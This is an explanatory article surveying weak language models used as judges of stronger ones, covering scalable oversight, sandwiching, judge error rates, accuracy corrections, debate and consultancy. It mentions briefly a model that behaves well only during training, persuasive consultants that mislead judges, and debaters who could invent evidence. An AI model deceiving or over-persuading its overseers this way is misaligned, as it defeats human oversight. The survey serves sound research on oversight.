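# Weak models as judges of stronger models and as stand-ins for human readers

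## What weak evaluators are and why they are used

A weak evaluator is a language model that grades, reads or labels the output of a more capable language model. Researchers and AI companies use weak evaluators in place of people, sometimes to save money and sometimes because the people who should do the checking can't. This is part of the study of scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), the weaker supervisor can be a person, a smaller model or a group of imperfect evaluators.

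A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write answers, arguments or computer code. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of attempt that scored well. Many models write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before their final answer. Ground truth is the known right answer or label that a researcher can check a verdict against, such as whether a piece of code passes a set of tests.

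### A proof its checkers could not have written

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, meaning that the theory has a firm mathematical basis. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The proof is 1,147 pages of ordinary mathematical prose. OpenAI asked a committee of five physicists to judge whether it was right, but according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they did not claim to understand it fully.

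The committee could reach a verdict because the proof had also been written in about a million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the prose proof dates from September 9, but the company held it back until the Lean version was complete in mid-October because the proof was long and complex.

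Even then, the computer had not settled whether the theorem proved was the one announced. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), written by the committee's members, calls this the hard question. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first a bit too weak to establish that the theory constructed is Yang–Mills theory, so the physicists had to write their own stronger tests, which the submission passed. The blogger still denies, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, that the result amounts to half of the Millennium Prize problem on the subject.

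Much machine-written work has no such safeguard. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts and withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the proofs without a Lean version. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of research-level proofs in prose is hard to establish without expert review. Research plans and legal opinions have no equivalent of Lean, so someone has to read and judge them, and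 that reader may be less able than the model that wrote them. One option is to use a weaker language model as the reader.

### Grader, proxy reader, source of labels

It is really three jobs, and a model can do well at one of them and badly at another.

A grader, or judge, reads an answer and returns a score, a ranking or a verdict of correct or incorrect. A good judge agrees with ground truth, so researchers test judges on tasks with known answers. They measure separately the share of correct answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that when a judge's verdicts serve as rewards in training, accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward.

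A proxy reader stands in for a human reader. If the weak model gets lost in a text, the researcher takes this as a sign that a person would too. A proxy is judged by how well it agrees with people, and ground truth may not matter. A proxy that catches an error every human reader misses has failed as a proxy, even if it would be useful as a grader. In practice, a correct text can be very hard to read. In September 2026 OpenAI published a 166-page AI-written solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. Mathematicians accepted it as correct because its Lean code compiled, but several of them told NPR that it was close to unreadable (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

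A weak model can also supply the labels used to train a stronger model. The test of these labels is how well the stronger model performs after training. It may end up better than its labels, an effect that researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. But labels that are right on average can still contain a pattern of mistakes that the stronger model learns to exploit.

### Why anyone would choose a weaker evaluator

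The most obvious reason to use a model as a judge is that human labels are expensive. Companies also usually collect human labels in batches, away from the training run. Elasky and colleagues note that this delays training and makes the labels less and less representative of the model's current answers. A model judge can grade each answer as it is produced.

A weaker model also lets the experimenter set the capability gap by choosing a smaller model, whereas a human expert's ability can't be adjusted. Elasky and colleagues measured the gap by having each model attempt the tasks alone. On competitive programming problems, the stronger model in one of their pairs solved 73.7% and its judge 65.2%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5%. A judge is weak only relative to the model it judges. Qwen3.5-35B is the weak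 judge in one of the programming pairs and the stronger model in another, where its judge solved 52%.

In AI safety, the main reason to use weak evaluators is to practice supervising models more capable than people. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued for this in a 2021 essay, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Cotra expected that people would eventually want to supervise models more capable than nearly all humans in nearly all domains, and argued that the closest available practice is to have particular people oversee models that already exceed them in particular ways. Serious problems would then appear while models are still too limited to do catastrophic harm and researchers have time to study them. Cotra acknowledged that a model might behave well only during training, and that it is unclear how much practice with today's models would reveal about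 that.

Cotra had people in mind as the weaker party. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weak models in place of human judges. This makes the experiment easy to repeat, but it adds an assumption about how similar the weak models are to human judges.

### Sandwiching

Much of this work uses an experimental design from the same essay. Cotra proposed "sandwiching" a model between people who are less capable than it at some task and people who are more capable, then looking for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. In one example, expert software engineers first fine-tune a model to write short functions, and people who cannot code then try to get the same performance from it by another process. In another, the model translates between English and French, and its supervisors know one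 language and have a dictionary for the other.

Bowman and colleagues turned this into a procedure. Non-experts try to get reliable performance from the model using any oversight technique they like, but without help from experts, even in written form. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded. Experts then compare the result with what careful expert supervision would have achieved. The researchers revise the technique and repeat the cycle until they can say whether techniques of that type work and, if not, how often and how badly they fail. They want a technique that succeeds on the first attempt, because if a model surpassed all human experts, no expert could check the result.

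In their own, simpler trial, participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant that was often wrong. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that mostly require specialised knowledge. The other came from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

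| Percentage of questions answered correctly | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, simplest prompt | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote of four | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, but worse than the experts. The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants for each set of questions. Each group originally had a fifth participant, whom the researchers excluded for doing so well unaided (84% and 89%) that the model was no longer the more capable party. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which a real supervisor of a superhuman system would not. More worrying,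 when the combined vote was as certain as the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY, so the procedure does not yet give supervisors the justified confidence it is supposed to.

The design has since moved to messier tasks. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to "vibe coding", in which a user with little software expertise describes a program in ordinary language and a model builds it. The user can't fully specify what they want or verify the result, and experts who took no part in the work assess how close the program came to what the user wanted. Many experiments with weak judges instead simplify the design by replacing the non-experts with a weak model and the experts with an answer key, so no people are involved.

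### Two assumptions

Such experiments depend on checking being easier than producing. A judge that can solve one puzzle in eight is useful only if it recognises many more right answers than it can find. Checking is obviously easier for some tasks, such as a sudoku, which takes perhaps an hour to solve and a minute to check. Formal mathematics is the extreme case. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with the company's model Claude in November 2026 fills about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any human to check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how a small piece of code, the Lean kernel, does the checking. The kernel could never have found the proof, but it can verify it because the proof leaves no step out.

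Prose often leaves out steps that the reader has to supply. A formal check doesn't necessarily show that the accompanying prose is correct, either. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution. Polished writing is also no longer a guide to the quality of the mathematics. A terrible mathematician used to be a terrible writer of mathematics too, but AI "has broken that signal," the mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science for *Proof by intimidation*.

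Cotra distinguished between models that exceed what people can demonstrate and models that exceed what people can evaluate. A 2020 model for summarising Reddit posts wrote better summaries than the posters had, yet human raters could still tell a good summary from a bad one. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. This does little harm in Go because each game ends with a winner. Evaluators face a serious problem in tasks that have no such clear outcome. One commenter under Cotra's essay compared the situation to a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the contract is for but cannot tell whether the text achieves it, and in the commenter's view centuries of practice have produced no good solution.

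The other assumption is that a weak model resembles a human evaluator. This matters to anyone using weak models to learn how people would fare, but not to a company that only wants accurate grades. Equal scores are poor evidence of resemblance, as the table above shows. On MMLU, unaided people and the model with the simplest prompt both got 57.2% right. Together they reached 75.4%, which would be hard to explain if they had been failing on the same questions for the same reasons. The participants' notes also suggest that the model's strengths differed from theirs. Participants learned to trust the assistant's recall of facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning.

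### Knowledge, reasoning and access

An evaluator can be weaker than the model it judges for different reasons. It may have a knowledge gap, meaning it lacks facts that the stronger model has, as most people do when they face an MMLU question on professional law. It may have a reasoning gap, meaning it has all the relevant information but can't work through it, as is usual when a small model grades a difficult program. Or it may have an access gap, meaning it could answer well if it could see the material. Access gaps are the easiest to create. Another commenter under Cotra's essay suggested taking people who could do the task and giving them too little time or withholding some of the facts, and the five-minute limit on QuALITY does this.

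The remedy depends on the kind of gap. A quotation can close an access gap. Bowman and colleagues found that their QuALITY participants asked the assistant for the relevant passage and then searched the story for it. On MMLU, the participants had no text to search, so they asked about facts one at a time and looked for inconsistencies, and they sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. Closing a reasoning gap requires the evaluator to do part of the reasoning itself, so a quotation is not enough.

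Kenton and colleagues tested debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. When the judge could not see the text in question, its verdicts were more accurate after a debate than when it answered alone. Results were mixed on tasks without this information gap, such as mathematics, coding and logic. In a review of earlier experiments, Elasky and colleagues observe that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. They infer that part of the gain came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. Experiments with hidden passages are therefore weak evidence about cases like the Yang–Mills proof, where the physicists could read all 1,147 pages.

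## Measuring how well a weak judge grades a stronger model

A judge's true positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its true negative rate is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Researchers need both because accuracy alone can make a useless judge look good. If the generator, the model that writes the answers, is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer is 90% accurate even though it never catches an error.

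Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates. That judge scores 50%, no better than a coin toss. Youden's J, an equivalent measure from medical testing, is the sum of the two rates minus one, so it is 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information and 1 for a perfect judge.

Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can make opposite errors, one accepting too many wrong answers and the other rejecting too many correct ones. A judge that rejects too much is a poor filter when there is no other answer to use instead. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), an AI agent given one attempt at each bug in real software fixed 32.5% of them. When a language model discarded the fixes it rated more likely wrong than right, the figure fell to 25.1% because some of the discarded fixes were correct.

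When current models write code to check work, that code is much more likely to reject a valid solution than to accept an invalid one. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check whether an AI agent had done its task properly. Every model had a lower true positive rate (21.1% to 70.2%) than true negative rate (79.2% to 96.3%). On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs rejected every attempt to cheat them but accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

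Models that simply read an answer and give a verdict tend to err the other way. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to competition mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. They conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, so nobody can safely guess it in advance.

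### The procedure

The first step is to collect answers from the model that the judge will grade. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues against substituting another model's mistakes or correct answers with errors planted in them, although both are easy to get. A judge can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the particular errors its generator tends to make. Gupta and Joshi mention a reward model, a model that scores answers with a number, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in one test. Those answers had been artificially corrupted, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the reward model catches mistakes a strong model makes by itself.

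The next step is to label a sample of the answers as right or wrong. If there is an answer key, a program can do this, though less reliably than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that automatic checkers had rejected, which found that about 38.5% were correct. The checkers had rejected most of these because of their language, formatting or notation. An answer key also covers only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning counts as correct. Without a key, experts have to label the answers, which is the expense the weak judge was supposed to avoid, so the sample is usually small.

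The judge then grades the same answers without seeing the labels, and the researcher computes the two rates separately. The sample needs enough wrong answers to estimate the true negative rate, and a strong generator produces few. If the generator is right 90% of the time, 100 labelled answers include about ten wrong ones. If the judge rejects five of those ten, its true negative rate could plausibly be between 19% and 81%. Researchers can add more wrong answers without distorting the result, because one rate is computed only from correct answers and the other only from wrong ones, but someone has to find and label them first.

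Finally, the researcher repeats all of this when the generator changes. This is the step people are most likely to skip, since the judge is still the same.

### Hard problems and strong generators

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a judge's error rates depend on the generator. The study tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Every model served as both generator and judge, so the study includes weak judges of strong models along with every other pairing. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 in general knowledge and 901 in reasoning in ordinary language.

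Each model attempted each problem 64 times. The share of correct attempts measured the model's own ability, and the average share across models measured how hard the problem was. The researchers then drew eight of the 64 answers, four correct and four incorrect where possible. A judge received the problem and one answer, wrote out its reasoning, then gave a verdict of correct or incorrect.

The judges' true positive rate was much higher on easy problems than on hard ones, while their true negative rate showed no clear trend with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi report that judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest.

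Judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one they are grading. When the problem is hard, the judge's own solution is often wrong, and the judge then rejects a correct answer because it disagrees with that solution. Zhou and colleagues had a language model search the judges' reasoning for such mistakes. It found them in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, which leaves more than half unexplained.

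The generator's strength mainly affected the true negative rate. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed a similar weakness in all three subjects. The true positive rate changed much less, staying mostly above 70% and approaching 100% for the strongest generators.

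Strong models might simply make their mistakes on harder problems, so Zhou and colleagues compared true negative rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. They also found the same trend among reasoning models and with the much larger Qwen3-235B.

Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that strong and weak models make different kinds of errors. A weak model's solution often contradicts itself, and a judge can notice a contradiction without being able to solve the problem. A strong model might overlook a case near the beginning and then reason correctly from there, so a judge that only checks whether the steps fit together misses the error. Zhou and colleagues saw this in individual solutions, then had a language model count surface-level errors in a larger set. Stronger models' solutions contained fewer of these errors. This is only a correlation, but it fits the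 explanation well. Superficial features of a text can also sway a judge in its favor.

A judge's true negative rate can fall without more errors getting through, because a stronger generator makes fewer of them. At the two rates above, if the weaker generator is wrong 40% of the time and the stronger one 10%, the judge would pass about 13 wrong answers out of every 100 from the weaker generator and 8 from the stronger. It would remove 27 of the weaker generator's errors but fewer than two of the stronger one's. The stronger generator's output would still be better after judging, almost entirely because it had fewer errors to begin with.

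### How capable the judge has to be

Companies often use the most capable model they can afford as a judge, assuming that a better problem solver is also better at checking solutions. Zhou and colleagues found that this is true on average but depends on the problem's difficulty.

On problems that the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the judge's own ability. On hard problems, which the models solved 10% to 30% of the time, extra ability hardly helped. Balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% in mathematics and did not improve at all in the other subjects, and judges did worse than chance on hard reasoning problems. On easy problems, balanced accuracy again rose roughly linearly with ability until the judge could solve about 90% of them, and then rose much faster.

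This affects whether a cheap judge can replace an expensive one. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the small Qwen2.5-7B as filters, discarding the answers each judge rejected and measuring how much more often the remaining answers were right. The small model did about as well as GPT-4o mainly on the easiest problems, the hardest problems and answers from strong generators, where neither filter raised accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points.

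Filtering worked best on generators of low to medium ability. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 points behind Gemma 2 27B before GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, and 2.5 points behind afterwards. Someone who mostly wants correct answers may therefore do better with a weaker generator whose mistakes a judge can catch, but this doesn't help someone who has to supervise the stronger model.

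A judge can also be too small to be useful. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a collection of paired answers in which one is known to be better. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and asked it to pick the better answer. Guessing would score 50%.

| Correct choices (%) | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
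|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult chat, verdict only | 44.5 | 46.6 | 60.1 |
| Difficult chat, reasoning first | 46.6 | 60.1 | 78.8 |
| Safety, verdict only | 47.8 | 71.6 | 84.2 |
| Safety, reasoning first | 48.1 | 71.7 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning tasks, verdict only | 51.5 | 65.8 | 77.1 |
| Reasoning tasks, reasoning first | 70.3 | 86.9 | 96.1 |

The smallest model scored below chance on difficult chat and on safety, even when it wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The larger two gained a lot from reasoning first, except on safety, where a written list of criteria took the largest model to 95.3%, well above its score with reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues say this is because grading safety is a matter of applying a policy. Reasoning raised the largest model's average score by 10.5 points with less than twice the computation, while showing it seven worked examples raised the score by 4.5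 points with about eight times the computation.

These sizes are not a general minimum, because RewardBench uses a fixed set of answers, and a judge that grades them well may miss the more coherent errors of a stronger generator. The judge also only has to choose between two answers, which is easier than deciding whether either one is right when both might be wrong.

#### Having the judge solve the problem first

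Judges already seem to compare answers with their own solutions, so it may help to have them write those solutions down first. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models answer each question, then gave each model its own answer as a reference when it graded other answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, this improved grading only for models that could answer more than about half of the questions correctly themselves. Below that threshold, the judge's reference is wrong too often, and the judge marks down correct answers for not matching it. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ between datasets.

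In ordinary grading, Lin and colleagues found that whether a judge could answer a question had little to do with whether it graded an answer to that question correctly. After they controlled for whether the answer was right, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. Zhou and colleagues found that better solvers were better judges overall, but they compared models with one another, whereas Lin and colleagues compared questions within the same model. One reason for the weak link is that the judges marked too many answers correct, by an average of 11 to 22 percentage points depending on the judge. The link was considerably stronger when the judges used their own answers as references.

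Lin and colleagues mostly had stronger models grade weaker ones, so their threshold is only indirect evidence about weak judges. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) shows the difficulty for weak judges more clearly by using a stricter version of the method. The judge commits to its own answer before it uses the candidate answer, then accepts the candidate only if the two match exactly. It can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake independently, so the share of wrong answers it accepts cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems.

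This guarantee is excellent for a judge that solves 95% of the problems, but worth very little for a weak judge. The rule also makes the judge reject any correct answer it couldn't have found, so a weak judge loses the advantage it depends on, which is that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Gemini 3 Flash solves ARC-AGI-2 puzzles only a fifth as often as the model it judges, so under this rule it could accept at most one in five of the stronger model's correct answers, even if the stronger model had also solved every puzzle it solved.

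### When the generator improves

Many judges are models fine-tuned for grading, and their training answers come from whatever generators existed at the time. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how long such a judge keeps grading well. They divided nine generators into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They then trained judges on answers from one group and tested them on answers from both.

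The researchers trained judges from three existing models, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 24 billion, using three different methods for each. In every test, a judge saw one right and one wrong answer from the same generator and had to pick the right one. The scores account for any tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first.

All nine judges trained on the weaker group's answers scored 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points lower on the stronger group's answers than on the weaker group's. Part of that drop might come from harder problems rather than from training, because each test pair needs a wrong answer and strong generators produce wrong answers mostly on harder problems. The retraining results are better evidence because they compare two judges on the same answers. When both graded the stronger group's answers, judges trained on that group's answers beat those trained on the weaker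 group's by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

The newly trained judges graded the weaker generators nearly as well as the old judges did, with scores ranging from 3.3 points lower to 2.1 points higher. Singh and colleagues also used one of the three methods to train an existing judge further on newer answers. For two of the three models, this worked about as well on strong answers as training a new judge from scratch.

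Judges did worse on questions that had not appeared in their training than on new answers to familiar questions, in some cases by about 10 points, which is more than any of the drops from a change of generator. A company that tests its judge on familiar questions will therefore overestimate how well it grades new questions, even if the answers in the test are new.

#### Resetting the threshold

A judge that seems unable to detect a stronger model's errors may just be too lenient towards that model. Iyengar tested this with 19 reward models, counting an answer as accepted if it scored above a chosen threshold. When the threshold was the same for both models being graded, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers were accepted. With these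 thresholds, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, about what one would expect by chance.

The stronger generator's answers, both right and wrong, seem to have received higher scores. The reward models still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, but the old threshold was now too low. Zhou and colleagues' results look partly similar, because their judges accepted more of a strong generator's answers, both right and wrong. Some of the fall from 68% to 17% may therefore be leniency that a stricter threshold could correct.

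Iyengar compared only two generators, both from the same family. With a wider capability gap, there might be errors that no threshold can separate from correct answers. Software tests and many judges give only a verdict, so their users have no threshold to adjust. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the standard tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Where a threshold can be adjusted, setting a new one still requires labelled correct answers from the new generator.

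### Correcting the acceptance rate

A company that uses a judge to evaluate a model often reports the share of answers that the judge accepted as though it were the model's accuracy. If the judge's two rates are known, a simple formula gives a better estimate. Write TPR and TNR for the true positive and true negative rates. The accepted answers consist of the correct ones that the judge recognised and the wrong ones that it missed:

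acceptance rate = accuracy × TPR + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − TNR)

Collecting the terms that contain the accuracy gives:

acceptance rate = accuracy × (TPR + TNR − 1) + (1 − TNR)

Solving for the accuracy gives the correction:

true accuracy = (acceptance rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator is Youden's J.

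The correction works only if the rates apply to the model being graded. In the following example, which uses invented figures, one judge grades two generators, A and B. B is stronger, and its errors are harder to spot.

| Illustrative figures | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50% | 60% |
| Judge's TPR | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Judge's TNR | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Answers accepted | 55% | 73.2% |
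| Accuracy corrected with the generator's own rates | 50% | 60% |
| Accuracy corrected with A's rates | 50% | 76% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 82% | 75% |

For B, the judge correctly accepts 0.60 × 0.92 = 55.2% of all answers and wrongly accepts 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%, for a total of 73.2%. With B's own rates, the formula gives (0.732 + 0.55 − 1) / (0.92 + 0.55 − 1), which is the true 60%. If the evaluator measured the judge only on A and used those rates for B, the formula would give (0.732 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1), or 76%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 73.2%. B's estimated lead over A would be 26 points, when the true lead is 10.

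Although B is the better model, its accepted answers are right only 75% of the time, compared with 82% (45 out of every 55) for A's. Someone who acts on whatever the judge approves would therefore make fewer mistakes with A. Asking B for more attempts would not help. Iyengar shows that when a system submits an accepted answer at random, its chance of being right on a given task levels off at the share of accepted answers that are right as the generator makes more attempts.

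#### What happens with real models

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the correction on questions from MMLU-Pro. Qwen 2.5 7B stood in for an established model that already has human labels, and Gemma 3 12B for a new model that has none. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right choice. Mistral Large is larger than both models it graded, so this is not a test of weak judges. However, the same arithmetic applies to a judge weaker than the models it grades, and such a judge's error rates are unlikely to be more stable than Mistral Large's.

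The judge graded biology answers poorly. Gemma answered 76.6% of the questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%, but in the labelled sample the judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's. It was also poor at catching errors from either model. J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Correcting both models' scores with Qwen's rates put Gemma's accuracy at about 24%.

| Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points (95% interval) | Mathematics | Biology |
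|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected acceptance rates | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Both corrected with Qwen's rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Each corrected with its own rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, labels for both models | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

In biology, the uncorrected figures put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made this error much worse. The corrected interval lies entirely below zero, so a reader would have had good reason to trust the wrong result. Shared rates can mislead even when the judge's J shows no obvious problem. In mathematics, J was moderate for both models, and the difference between the two values was small enough to be chance, but the shared correction still turned a near tie into a clear win for Qwen.

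The size of the error follows from the formula. If an evaluator corrects one model with rates measured on another, the estimate is off by

(accuracy × difference in TPR − (1 − accuracy) × difference in TNR) / J

where the accuracy belongs to the model under evaluation, each difference is that model's rate minus the borrowed one, and J comes from the borrowed rates. In the invented example this is (0.60 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.25) / 0.70, which accounts for all of the 16 points by which B's estimate was too high. Because J is the divisor, a poor judge magnifies any mismatch. At a J of 0.1, a one-point discrepancy in the acceptance rate becomes a ten-point error in the estimate. Fiedler shows that this is true of any method that shares rates between models in this way, because a poor judge shrinks the difference between two models and the only way to recover it is to scale it up again.

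Measuring each model's own rates removes the systematic error but not the magnification, so the interval for biology is still very wide. PPI++ works better. It starts from the accuracy on the labelled answers and adjusts it using the difference in the judge's acceptance rate between labelled and unlabelled answers. When the judge is poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels. But its interval for biology did not contain the true difference. Fiedler recommends that evaluators publish both rates and J, with intervals, for every model they compare, and make weaker claims when J is low.

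An uncorrected comparison can also match the truth by luck. On law questions it gave Gemma a lead of 2.5 points, almost exactly the true 2.6, because the judge happened to overrate both models substantially and by nearly the same amount.

Using human labels alone can be better than adding a judge's verdicts. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied how to certify that a model's failure rate is below a set limit, using 100 answers labelled by people and 10,000 labelled by a judge. Their test estimates the judge's rates, including its true positive rate, from the 100 human labels, then uses a wider safety margin to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. They count a correctly flagged failure as a true positive, so their true positive rate is what Zhou and colleagues call the true negative rate. The test certifies reliable models more often than one based on the human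 labels alone if the judge is good, but less often if the judge is poor. Every practical method they tried performed worse than an ideal version of the test that used the judge's exact rates.

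## Helping a weak judge with a critic or a debate

A judge that misses an error in a strong model's answer may still recognise it when another model points it out. Researchers have therefore given weak judges extra text along with the answer. This text can be the generator's defence of its answer, or a review from a critic, which is a model that examines the answer and either reports flaws or agrees with it.

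Elasky and colleagues compared four arrangements, listed here from cheapest to most expensive. Prices are per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and exclude the cost of writing the answer.

| Arrangement | What the judge sees besides the problem | Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The answer | $0.06 | $0.43 |
| One critique | The answer and the critic's opening statement, which agrees or disagrees with it | $0.13 | $0.76 |
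| Consultancy | The answer and the generator's speeches defending it | $0.22 | $1.48 |
| Full debate | The answer, the critic's opening statement and further speeches from both sides | $0.49 | $1.55 |

In consultancy, one model, the consultant, defends an answer and nobody argues against it. In many experiments, the researchers assign the answer, which is wrong half the time, so a judge that always accepts the consultant's answer is right 50% of the time. In open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it would have given anyway, so the same judge is as accurate as the consultant. Debate can therefore beat consultancy much more easily when the answer is assigned than when the consultant chooses it.

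### When the judge cannot see the evidence

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so a judge who couldn't find the truth alone might recognise it when two equally capable models argue. In the first tests, people debated questions about QuALITY stories for one or two turns, but this did not make the judges more accurate. In a later experiment, which Julian Michael describes in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, researchers hired half of New York University's debate team, and judges who had not read the story did significantly better after debate than after consultancy.

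In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters. The debaters could read the story, and they argued for opposing answers over three rounds before a judge who could not read it. A tool showed the judge which of their quotations appeared in the text. The judge then chose between the two answers, so guessing would score 50%.

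Model judges were right 48% of the time with no help, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate. Human judges were right 60%, 78% and 88% of the time, respectively. Debate added 28 points for both, but consultancy added 18 points for people and only 6 for models. According to Michael, consultancy helped models less because the model judge accepted the consultant's answer far too readily, about 90% of the time.

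Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one another model rated most persuasive. This made the judge more accurate in debates, because the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, but more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. This matters because training would reward a model for persuading its judge.

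The results depend heavily on the quotation tool. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to find out. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to the text. A model judge that could read the story got 92.5% right without any debate.

### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the consultant and debaters on nine tasks, including some where the judge was weaker than the debaters but had the same information. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

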